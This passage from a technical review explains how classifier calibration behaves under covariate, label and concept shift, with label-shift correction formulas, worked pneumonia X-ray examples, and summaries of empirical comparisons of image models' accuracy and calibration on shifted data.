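and its average error on new data is Σₓ P_new(x) × e(x). A covariate shift changes only the weights P_new(x). If e(x) is zero for every X-ray, the average is zero whatever the weights are. This is the argument of van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, who states the result as a theorem about "perfectly calibrated" models. The theorem needs e(x) to be zero for every individual input, which is more than the usual definition of calibration requires. G meets the usual definition on the old data and still fails on the new data.

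Accuracy has no such protection. A model with exact probabilities picks the most probable class for each input and is right with that probability, so its accuracy on new data is

Σₓ P_new(x) × maxᵧ P(y | x)

Accuracy falls whenever ambiguous cases become more common. No other model with the same inputs could do better, so a hospital that sees more of these cases can't solve the problem with more training. It needs better inputs, such as a repeat X-ray taken after its scanner is repaired.

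The theorem also requires that every input in the new data could have occurred in the training data, which statisticians call the support condition. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, those data provide no information about P(y | x) for the new images. The condition can fail badly in practice. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models as judges that estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They used eight tasks, including maths problems, summaries and computer code. A simple classifier using only the words of the questions could typically separate two tasks perfectly (median AUROC 1.0), so by that measure the tasks didn't overlap. A different way of representing the text might have shown some overlap.

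Even where the support condition holds, confirming that a real model gives exact probabilities would require strong assumptions that are typically impossible to check (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*). The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for deciding whether to trust a particular model.

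Van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect can help predict whether a model's AUC or its calibration will stay the same when the model is used on different patients. A prognosis usually goes from causes to effects, for example from age and diabetes to a future heart attack. If a model is moved from a general practice to a diabetes clinic, the inputs change but their effect on the heart may not. In that case, a model with exact probabilities stays calibrated, but its AUC can change. A diagnosis usually goes from effects back to causes, for example from a brain scan to a stroke. If that model is moved to a specialist stroke centre, strokes become more common but look the same on a scan. This is label shift, in which AUC stays the same and calibration gets worse. If the new setting changes how causes produce their effects, both AUC and calibration can change.

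Van Amsterdam checked part of this theory against 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models. As predicted, the variance in AUC was larger for prognostic models, at about 8.2 times that for diagnostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no numerical measures of calibration, so they could not be used to test the claim about calibration. Many diagnostic models also use risk factors such as age, which are causes rather than effects of the disease.

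### Correcting for label shift

Label shift is easier to deal with because it changes only how common each class is. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). If P(x | y) stays the same, one can replace the old class frequency with the new one and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P_new(y | x) = w(y) × P_old(y | x) / Σₖ w(k) × P_old(k | x), where w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

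The shadow from the first section meant an 81% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai. To correct this probability for the NIH data, we divide the NIH class frequencies by those at Mount Sinai, which gives weights of 0.012 / 0.342 = 0.035 for pneumonia and 0.988 / 0.658 = 1.50 for no pneumonia. The corrected probability is 0.81 × 0.035 / (0.81 × 0.035 + 0.19 × 1.50), or about 9%. This matches the earlier result, but the calculation no longer uses how often the shadow appears with and without pneumonia.

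Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example in which two classes are equally common at first and one then grows to 80% of cases. The weights (each class's new frequency divided by its old one) are 1.6 and 0.4, so a case that had a 50% probability of belonging to the growing class should now get 80%. Old probabilities between 40% and 60% rise to between about 73% and 86%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also prove that the formula works for groups of cases with similar scores. If inputs undergo label shift, so does any score calculated from them. Tasche contrasts this with covariate shift, which may not carry over from inputs to scores. With two classes, ordinary calibration on the old data is therefore enough, and the model doesn't need exact probabilities for individual inputs. With more classes, the model has to satisfy the full condition from the previous section, because the formula uses the whole list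 of probabilities.

The formula also requires the new class frequencies. A hospital sometimes knows how common a disease is among its patients. If not, it can estimate the frequencies from unlabelled cases by maximum likelihood. One common procedure starts with the old frequencies, uses the formula to correct the model's probabilities for each new case, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate of the frequencies, and repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that maximum likelihood outperformed two leading alternatives across a range of data sets, provided the researchers calibrated the model first. Newer methods, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still calibrate the model on the old data because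 overconfident classifiers distort the estimate.

Errors on the old data can also grow in the correction. If κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one, Podkopaev and Ramdas show that

new error ≤ 2κ × old error + 2 × (largest error in the weights) / (smallest nonzero weight)

where the error for a group of cases is the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. κ is 4 in their example but about 43 for a move from Mount Sinai to NIH. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller, but a large change in prevalence clearly calls for good calibration to begin with.

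All of this assumes that the shift is label shift, which a small labelled sample can sometimes rule out. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so a real change in AUC means that the shift is not label shift alone. In the study by Zech and colleagues, AUC fell in Indiana by more than chance would readily explain, so correcting for prevalence alone would not have been enough.

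Using the correction for the wrong kind of shift can make predictions worse. When Afrin and Shihab simulated label shift, the correction improved the judges' Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 with estimated frequencies and to 0.173 with the true ones. They then recalibrated eight judges on one task, applied the correction, and tested them on another task, for 448 combinations of judge and tasks. In 49% of these cases, the Brier score was worse than with no adjustment. It rose by 0.023 on average, although the 95% interval (−0.050 to 0.088) includes zero.

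### Why concept shift needs new labels

No such formula exists for concept shift, because P(y | x) itself has changed and unlabelled data contain only x. Suppose a hospital starts counting possible pneumonia as pneumonia, as Mount Sinai's labelling software did. The X-rays look the same as before, so they don't show that the correct answers have changed.

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that no procedure can guarantee calibration on new data if it uses only the old data and unlabelled new cases. In their proof, all the new cases look alike, but 25% of them are positive in one possible world and 75% in another. The available data are the same in both worlds, so the procedure must return the same probability in both. An answer of 50% is wrong by 25 points in either world, and any other answer is wrong by more than 25 points in one of them.

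The same difficulty arises when one doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred. In the example with a class that grows from 50% to 80%, the new inputs could equally have come from a covariate shift that made the same kinds of input more common. If so, an input that had a probability of 50% should stay at 50%, whereas under label shift it should rise to 80%. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell the two apart. That takes labels or outside knowledge, such as a reason to believe that an epidemic has made the disease more common without changing its symptoms.

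### The confidence gap after a shift

For any kind of shift, simple arithmetic connects the change in accuracy with the change in confidence. With 1 for the old data and 2 for the new, the new confidence gap is

conf₂ − acc₂ = (conf₁ − acc₁) + (acc₁ − acc₂) − (conf₁ − conf₂)

The gap on the new data equals the gap on the old data plus the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. So a model with no gap on the old data will have none on the new data only if its confidence falls by exactly as much as its accuracy. H's confidence and accuracy both fell by 12 points, whereas G's confidence didn't fall at all.

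The gap on new data depends on the gap on the old data as well as on how far accuracy and confidence fall. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.76 on the old data, so its gap is −0.09. (The next section shows that some recent image models are underconfident in this way.) On new data, its accuracy falls by 0.12 and its confidence by 0.04. The new gap is −0.09 + 0.12 − 0.04 = −0.01, which is close to zero even though confidence fell only a third as much as accuracy.

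Suppose the developers had first corrected the old gap to zero, for instance by temperature scaling, and the losses stayed the same. The new gap would be 0 + 0.12 − 0.04 = +0.08.

| | Old accuracy | Old confidence | Old gap | New accuracy | New confidence | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 85% | 76% | −9 points | 73% | 72% | −1 point |
| Old gap corrected to zero | 85% | 85% | 0 | 73% | 81% | +8 points |

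The correction improved calibration on the old data but worsened it on the new data. Recalibration usually also changes how much confidence drops after the shift, so the new gap wouldn't be exactly 8 points. But the example shows why good calibration on the old data may come from a correction that worsens calibration after a shift, and why a small gap on the new data may be luck.

The size of the gap also sets a minimum for ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out between bins in the gap but not in ECE:

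ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / n) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)| ≥ |Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / n) × (accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ))| = |acc − conf|

Afrin and Shihab prove the same result for the true calibration error, without bins. In the example, the corrected model has an ECE of at least 8 points on the new data. The uncorrected model's ECE is at least 1 point and could be much higher.

Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme case of this. A judge gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. On the old task, these probabilities are right. On the new task they are reversed, so 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and 25% of the high-scoring ones. On both tasks, half of the answers are correct and the mean score is 50%, so the gap between the two is zero, but the calibration error rises from 0 on the old task to 50 points on the new one.

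A change in accuracy by itself is an even weaker guide, because it leaves out the change in confidence. In Afrin and Shihab's 448 combinations of judge and tasks, larger differences in accuracy between the tasks went with slightly less benefit from recalibration on the old task. The correlation was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. It would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if they had measured accuracy and the benefit of recalibration on the same labelled answers. (The accuracies here are the shares of correct answers that the judges had to assess.)

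They also turned the minimum into a test that rejects a recalibrated judge when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. To avoid false alarms, the test must allow for chance variation in every average it uses. In simulations with a limit of 10 points, it caught only 13% of the bad cases even with 1,024 labelled answers from each task, so passing it is little evidence of good calibration.

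### Calibration in several domains at once

So far, the old data have come from a single distribution. With labelled data from several hospitals, developers can check whether a score means the same thing at each one, which may help them judge what it will mean at hospitals the model has not seen. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of a model that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may be using a feature whose relation to the illness differs between hospitals. They call this a spurious correlation, and their example is the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

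In one of their experiments, a model classifies handwritten digits as low or high, and each digit is in one of two colours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. Colour indicates it 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another and only 10% in a new domain. The training domains are the same size and the two classes are equally common.

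| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, training domain 1 | Accuracy, training domain 2 | Accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 85% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Uses shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the pooled training data, the colour model is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the shape model. But it is underconfident in one training domain and overconfident in the other, which shows up only when calibration is measured in each domain separately. The shape model is calibrated in both training domains, and it remains accurate and calibrated in the new domain.

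The guessing model is also calibrated in every domain, so Wald and colleagues require some guarantee of accuracy too. Calibration in every domain can show that a model avoids unreliable features, but a model can also avoid them by using no features at all. To choose between trained models, they suggest setting a minimum accuracy on data from the training domains and then, among the models that meet it, taking the one with the lowest average ECE across those domains.

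The formal condition is that P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p in each training domain. A model that meets it is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains, because the true rate at a given score is the same in each domain and so does not depend on their proportions. H is calibrated for any mix of X-rays for the same reason.

Guaranteeing calibration in completely new domains requires stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier which is calibrated in enough training domains gives zero weight to every spurious feature, and so stays calibrated in every domain of the kind they consider. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed within each class, that the training domains differ enough from one another, and that there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features. The Camelyon17 tumour slides come from only five hospitals, so even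 if all five were used for training, the theorem would cover at most two spurious features. A second theorem, for models that predict a quantity, also allows for causes whose distribution varies between domains.

The theory also assumes no hidden variables and no direct effect of the domain on the label. The first theorem adds the assumption that each class is equally common in every domain. The pneumonia data break this last assumption, since prevalence differed greatly between hospitals. Even a network that used only features of the lungs would probably be miscalibrated at some of those hospitals, so poor calibration in one domain doesn't prove that a model relies on spurious features.

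Wald and colleagues describe the theorems as motivation for their method rather than a full justification, and their experiments go well beyond linear models. Across the 300 networks they trained on the coloured digits, average ECE in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new domain, although that data set was designed around a single spurious feature.

They also tested the idea on the real-world shifts in WILDS by supplementing the usual training objective with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. For land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. For tumour slides from an unseen hospital, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the original model's results varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs).

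A simpler variant adjusted the networks' outputs without changing the networks. On the satellite images, fitting the adjustment to all domains together gave an accuracy of 33.1%, while fitting it to the worst-performing domain gave 37.2%. The two approaches did equally well on the tumour slides.

More recent work extends calibration to groups within a single data set. Multicalibration requires small errors in many overlapping groups, which is stricter than calibration on average but easier to achieve than an exact probability for every input. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration carries over to a family of covariate shifts. Suppose a nonnegative function h(x) measures how much more common each input becomes. If h(x) times the error averages less than α on the old data, and h(x) averages m on that data, then the average error on the new data is less than α / m.

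For a shift to a single group, h(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so m is the group's share of the old data. If α is 1 point, the limit is 2 points for a group that made up half of the old data and 20 points for a group that made up 5%. The theorem applies to predicted quantiles, such as the length of stay that 90% of patients will not exceed. It limits only the average error in the new data, so errors in opposite directions could still cancel out within the group.

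## What comparisons of image models have shown

The first large comparisons of image models under distribution shift measured only accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the remake of the ImageNet test set, models lost accuracy, but their scores stayed close to the straight line given earlier. According to this line, a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet gets about 46% on the new photographs, a loss of 13.6 points, and a model with 80% gets about 69%, a loss of 11.4 points. Anyone who needs a model for the new photographs can therefore pick the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy.

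Later comparisons found many exceptions to this rule, so comparing accuracy on familiar data is not always enough to choose a robust model. Their results conflict on whether calibration follows accuracy in the same way. If both patterns held for every shift, one ranking of models would serve for both requirements.

### How far accuracy carries over

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the straight-line pattern on a much wider range of tasks. They took nine kinds of network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on data for a new task. From 36 existing data sets they formed 172 pairs, each with an in-distribution set and a shifted set that shares its classes. They also varied the training settings and the number of training examples, which gave more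 than 31,000 networks. They plotted accuracy on the shifted set against in-distribution accuracy for each pair and saw four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Is in-distribution accuracy a good guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Trained on clip art, tested on sketches | Yes |
| Vertical line | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs | No, because networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy do very differently on the shifted set |
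| Horizontal line near zero | Trained on infographics, tested on quick drawings | No, because every network does badly on the shifted set |
| No clear trend | Trained at one camera-trap location, tested at another | Hardly |

Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation that the vertical lines appeared because the in-distribution task was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If some networks were better overall, the same ones should do best on every shifted dataset, but their ranking looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

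The study found no case in which networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data, so choosing the network with the best in-distribution accuracy is still sensible. In-distribution accuracy was also the best predictor of shifted accuracy among the measures that need only one data set. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images and accuracy under adversarial attack each added little to it. Accuracy on a different shifted data set, from a real source, was a better predictor than any of these. A hospital that wants to know how its model will perform elsewhere would probably learn more from testing it on a few hundred labelled X-rays from another hospital than on blurred copies of its own.

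The shifted versions of ImageNet were unusual in that networks' results on them lay almost perfectly on a line, as earlier studies had reported. But robustness on these sets did little to predict robustness on the other tasks once ordinary ImageNet accuracy was taken into account.

Averaged over all tasks, the nine kinds of network lost between 26 and 30 points of accuracy on shifted data, and these losses varied less than the networks' in-distribution accuracy. The best was DeiT, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Its error rate rose from 10.1% in-distribution to 36.4% on shifted data. The worst was DenseNet169, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters. Its error rate rose from 14.5% to 44.3%. The differences between networks may not come from their architectures, because their original developers trained them with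 different methods and sometimes on different data.

### Calibration as a separate property

Wenzel and colleagues measured ECE on the same networks and then ran a factor analysis, which reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying quantities. They kept four factors. The first covered accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and attacked pictures, and the second appeared only in results on shifted data. The third consisted almost entirely of ECE, and the fourth almost entirely of a measure of unequal treatment of groups. In these data, then, a network's accuracy was a weak predictor of its calibration.

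Calibration also carried over worst. For each measure, the team checked how well a network's in-distribution score predicted its score on shifted data, and the correlation was lowest for ECE. ECE on corrupted images predicted ECE under a real shift noticeably better than in-distribution ECE did, so corrupted images were more useful here than they had been for accuracy. ECE on another real shifted set was again the best predictor.

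Calibration had a strong positive correlation with accuracy under distribution shift on one set of camera-trap photographs, but a strong negative one on satellite images from WILDS. Wenzel and colleagues found that good calibration in several domains went with higher accuracy in a new domain on some tasks and lower accuracy on others. This is a problem for the idea from Wald and colleagues that calibration across several domains is a sign of reliable features. However, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned their networks in the ordinary way, so they did not test the training penalty that Wald and colleagues had proposed.

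### Whether more accurate models are better calibrated

Studies on ImageNet had already given two opposite answers to this question. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the first. Minderer and colleagues summarise it as finding that neural networks had become much more accurate over the preceding decade but were poorly calibrated, that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and that calibration could deteriorate even while the error rate fell. The networks were typically overconfident. The evidence on size came from deeper and wider versions of one kind of convolutional network, the ResNet. If the trend had continued, every gain in accuracy from larger networks would have come with worse calibration.

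Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with 180 models from 16 families, testing them on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Two recent families without convolutions, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. A weak form of the older pattern remained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the larger models in most families were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE.

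On shifted data, the effect of model size reversed. As Minderer and colleagues made the corruptions more severe, error rate and ECE both rose, but they tended to rise more slowly in larger models. Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the natural shifts too, and the models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet stayed Pareto-optimal on the shifted sets. The team concluded that it is reasonable to hope that good in-distribution calibration will carry over to unexpected shifts.

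Some correlation under shift is expected from the way the confidence gap is calculated. If confidence falls by about the same amount in two models, the gap grows more in the model whose accuracy falls further. A model that keeps its accuracy therefore tends to keep its calibration too, even if its confidence responds no more to the shift. The known bias of ECE also adds to the correlation, because it inflates the values of less accurate models. This bias is unlikely to be the main cause, because the same families ranked highest when the team used other versions of ECE, or the Brier score after removing the part that error rate predicts.

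Minderer and colleagues first tested whether the amount of pretraining explained the differences between families. They compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the three versions of one BiT model had ECEs of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points. Longer training made models more accurate but somewhat less well calibrated. Because neither model size nor pretraining could account for the differences between families, the team suspected the architecture, though they did not isolate its effect.

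This is hard to reconcile fully with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that in-distribution calibration predicts shifted calibration poorly. The choice of tasks is a likely reason. Minderer and colleagues tested on shifted versions of a single task, ImageNet classification, where in-distribution and shifted results correlate most closely. Wenzel and colleagues used ten tasks, some with only ten training examples per class.

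*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) also found a different answer on a different task. Segmentation models label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. The team compared older models built on ResNets with newer ones, most of which were transformers. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 European cities in daytime and mostly good weather. The team tested them on street scenes from in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and on ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

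De Jorge and colleagues scored the labels by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the combined area of the two, then averaging over classes. Error is 100% minus this score. On ACDC, the newer models' error was about twice the best model's error on Cityscapes, and the ResNet models' error was about three times that baseline. The newer models were clearly more robust, but ECE rose by a factor of about 40 for old and new models alike. That factor is so large partly because the models were very well calibrated on Cityscapes, where ECE was at most about 2 points. On ACDC it was between about 16 and 22 points, which is poor in absolute terms. They saw no clear relation between error and ECE on any of the three data sets.

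Two of the newer designs, SETR and Segmenter, were hardly better than the ResNets on Cityscapes but among the best on ACDC. This resembles the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues found. A developer who had tested only on Cityscapes would have had little reason to prefer these two designs.

The comparison also covered discrimination, which is how well a model gives lower confidence to the pixels it gets wrong than to those it gets right. The ResNets did better at this on Cityscapes, while the newer models did better on ACDC. A further test measured whether a model's average confidence in a picture can be used to tell that the picture comes from outside Cityscapes. The more accurate models did worse, and a small ResNet-18 did best. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that stays accurate in rain should lose less confidence there. However, the newer models' ECE shows that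 their confidence on ACDC was not justified, so this does not excuse their result.

### Newer models that start out underconfident

In the comparisons by Minderer and colleagues and by de Jorge and colleagues, calibration errors mostly grew under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a group of models whose errors shrank. They compared three older models (a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), though these date from about 2022. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers that were first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

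The team tested all six on ImageNet and on 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types of corruption at five severities each, and the other two were ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. They calculated ECE with 15 bins holding equal numbers of answers, and repeated the analysis with 25 and 50 bins and with other measures.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but less well calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 percentage points, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points. This looks like the pattern of 2017, except that the newer models are underconfident rather than overconfident. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence is about 77%, some 9 points below its accuracy.

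As photographs were corrupted more severely, all six models lost accuracy, but ECE rose steadily in the older models and fell in the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, ECE also fell in the newer models, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and rose in the older ones, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. On ImageNet-A, calibration got much worse in the older models but stayed about the same in the newer ones, with ConvNeXt's ECE improving slightly.

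ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50, however, because it contains only images that the network misclassified. The results on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C don't have this bias.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the split to how the models were calibrated before the shift. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every model. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident but moves an underconfident model's gap towards zero, as in the earlier example where the gap went from −9 points to −1.

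### When a falling ECE counts as robustness

Hekler and colleagues describe the newer models as having "improved robustness against distribution shift". Whether a falling ECE shows robustness depends on how the models' confidence changed. Suppose one model has a confidence gap of −9 points on the old data and another has a gap of +3. On new photographs, accuracy falls by 10 points in both and confidence falls by 7, so the gaps become −6 and +6. If each model's calibration errors all have the same sign, ECE falls by 3 points in the first model and rises by 3 in the second, even though the confidence of both responded to the shift in the same way and both are now equally far from calibration.

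The ImageNetV2 results could be largely of this kind. Hekler and colleagues give the range of changes in ECE for each group, and adding that range to a model's ECE on ImageNet gives roughly its ECE on ImageNetV2.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet | Change on ImageNetV2 (range for the group) | Implied ECE on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4 points | −2.2 to −3.7 points | 5.7 to 7.2 points |
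| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8 points | +1.6 to +5.1 points | 5.4 to 8.9 points |

The implied ranges overlap, so the model whose calibration "improved" may not have been better calibrated on the new photographs than the one whose calibration "worsened". The sizes of the changes also overlap (2.2 to 3.7 points and 1.6 to 5.1 points). ImageNetV2 therefore gives little reason to think that the newer models' confidence followed their accuracy more closely.

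The study offers better evidence for that elsewhere. Hekler and colleagues conclude from plots of accuracy against confidence that shifts moved the newer models only slightly towards overconfidence and the older ones much further. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on ImageNet-A. If its gap was about −9 points on ImageNet and between −9 and 0 on ImageNet-A, its confidence must have fallen nearly as much as its accuracy. For example, if accuracy fell by 30 points, confidence must have fallen by at least 21. Keeping confidence in step with accuracy is a form of robustness, and it would be valuable in a model with any starting gap.

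A fall in ECE alone does not show how a model's confidence has changed relative to its accuracy. The change in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy is a better measure because it doesn't depend on where the model started. A model that goes from 9 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence has the same ECE before and after, even though its signed gap has changed by 18 points.

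Underconfidence offsets the effect of a shift only up to a point. If a model starts 9 points underconfident and a shift raises its confidence by 9 points relative to its accuracy, it is calibrated on average, but a stronger shift makes it overconfident. Someone who uses the probabilities only on the shifted data may not care why the ECE is low there, but would have to know the strength of the shift in advance to rely on it. Underconfidence is also a drawback on familiar data. A hospital that refers every answer with less than 80% confidence to a radiologist would refer many cases in which the model's true accuracy was well above 80%, although Hekler and colleagues point out that caution may be preferable in medicine.

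It is not clear why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list the architecture, the amount and variety of pretraining data and the training methods as possible causes, but they did not train models to separate these effects. The six models differ in all of these respects, so comparing them cannot show which ones matter. The amount of pretraining data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the older ViT was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet.

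### The same models on medical images

The pattern disappeared when Hekler and colleagues tested models on medical images. They took four of the architectures (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT), pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on four datasets. These were 780 ultrasound images of breast lesions (two classes), 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions (seven classes), 5,586 chest X-rays of children (two classes) and 109,309 scans of the retina (four classes).

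On familiar data from all four sets, both convolutional networks, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than both transformers, ViT and BEiT. Minderer and colleagues had suspected that doing without convolutions helped calibration, but these results suggest that any such benefit doesn't extend to smaller medical data sets. Hekler and colleagues propose, but didn't test, that convolutional networks did better because they are predisposed to pick up local textures and edges, which matter a great deal in medical images.

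For the skin photographs, they also measured the effect of shift by applying 15 corruptions, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners and written characters. ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and ECE changed the least under corruption, but ConvNeXt was still the most accurate model and had the lowest ECE.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that the falling ECE on ImageNet came from the training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar pictures, rather than the architecture, because the same architectures behaved differently after fine-tuning. The evidence is limited to one medical data set with artificial corruptions, since they did not test the other three under shift.

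### Whether robustness can stand in for calibration

Measuring calibration on shifted data requires labels from the new source, so an easier substitute would be useful. Some researchers have used robustness as that substitute, reasoning that a well-calibrated model should also do well on unfamiliar data. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined this with NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks. The study covered 39,234 designs, each trained separately on three sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet), for a total of 117,702 networks.

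For 6,466 of the designs, they ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by ECE and by several measures of robustness, including accuracy on pictures with snow, noise or blur and accuracy under adversarial attack. They compared the ECE ranking with each of the others using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

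Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, all the robustness measures correlated strongly with ECE. When Tao and colleagues extended the comparison to the 4,000 most accurate, most of these correlations vanished. Only a few measures, such as accuracy under one standard type of attack, kept a strong correlation. They conclude that robustness can indicate calibration only among networks that are already accurate.

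Even among the top 1,000 models, a robustness measure may add little information beyond ordinary accuracy, which was also strongly correlated with ECE. This comparison also measured ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so the correlations only show whether robustness goes with good calibration on familiar data. A developer worried about a new camera needs to know how well calibrated the model is on that camera's images.

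Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but across all networks there was no clear pattern. Tao and colleagues suspect that some earlier claims about model size suffer from survivorship bias, because researchers rarely publish calibration results for designs that performed badly. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse and then improved as networks grew. On the reduced ImageNet, it got worse as the networks got wider, with ECE rising from about 3% to 8%.

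They also found that a design's calibration on one data set is a poor predictor of its calibration on another. The designs' ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 was unrelated to their ranking on the reduced ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate designs the correlation was negative. This is compatible with the finding of Minderer and colleagues that the best models on ImageNet remained the best on its shifted versions. That study tested the same trained models on new pictures of the same classes, whereas here each data set had its own classes and its own trained networks. A developer therefore can't choose an architecture for X-rays by looking up which one was best calibrated on photographs of animals and vehicles.

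### Comparisons from 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite-image models that started out equally well calibrated, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting Hekler and colleagues' results. The team tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, by keeping each encoder fixed and training a small classifier on top of it. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one had random filters and no training. The team used four data sets for classification and five for segmentation, and simulated realistic disturbances, such as cloud, at increasing severities.

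On clear images, the satellite encoders and the general ones were indistinguishable in accuracy and calibration across the four classification sets. The satellite encoders became more overconfident under every kind of disturbance and at every severity. Two of the sets contain only ordinary colour images, so every encoder received the same input. On these two sets, average ECE on clear images was 2.3 points for the satellite encoders and 2.4 for the general ones, while at the third severity of cloud it was 44 points for the satellite encoders and 25 for the general ones.

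The initial gap between confidence and accuracy on clear images can't explain this difference. ECE is always at least as large as that gap, so the average gap was at most about 2.4 points in either direction. The satellite encoders' confidence therefore fell too little for the accuracy they lost. Calibration on clear images also didn't predict which group would do worse, which weakens the hope that good in-distribution calibration will carry over.

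Accuracy rankings were no more stable. As severity rose, the encoders' ranking on disturbed images became less like their ranking on clear images, and by the third severity level the two were only weakly related. At the highest severity of cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, and the models were still overconfident.

The satellite encoders did not do best, even though they were trained on far more satellite images than the general encoders were. This result isn't a clean test of Hekler and colleagues' suggestion that extensive pretraining on similar pictures protects calibration. Six of the seven general encoders were trained on labelled pictures, while most of the satellite encoders were trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and this difference in method may matter more than the difference in images. Lehmann and colleagues also left the encoders unchanged, whereas Hekler and colleagues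 fine-tuned theirs.

To look for a reason, Lehmann and colleagues measured how much each encoder's output changed when they disturbed an image. The satellite encoders' output changed less but lost just as much of the information needed for the task, so the smaller change did not indicate greater robustness. A plausible explanation for the overconfidence is that the classifier on top received numbers much like those for a clear image and so returned a similar confidence, even though the numbers were less informative.

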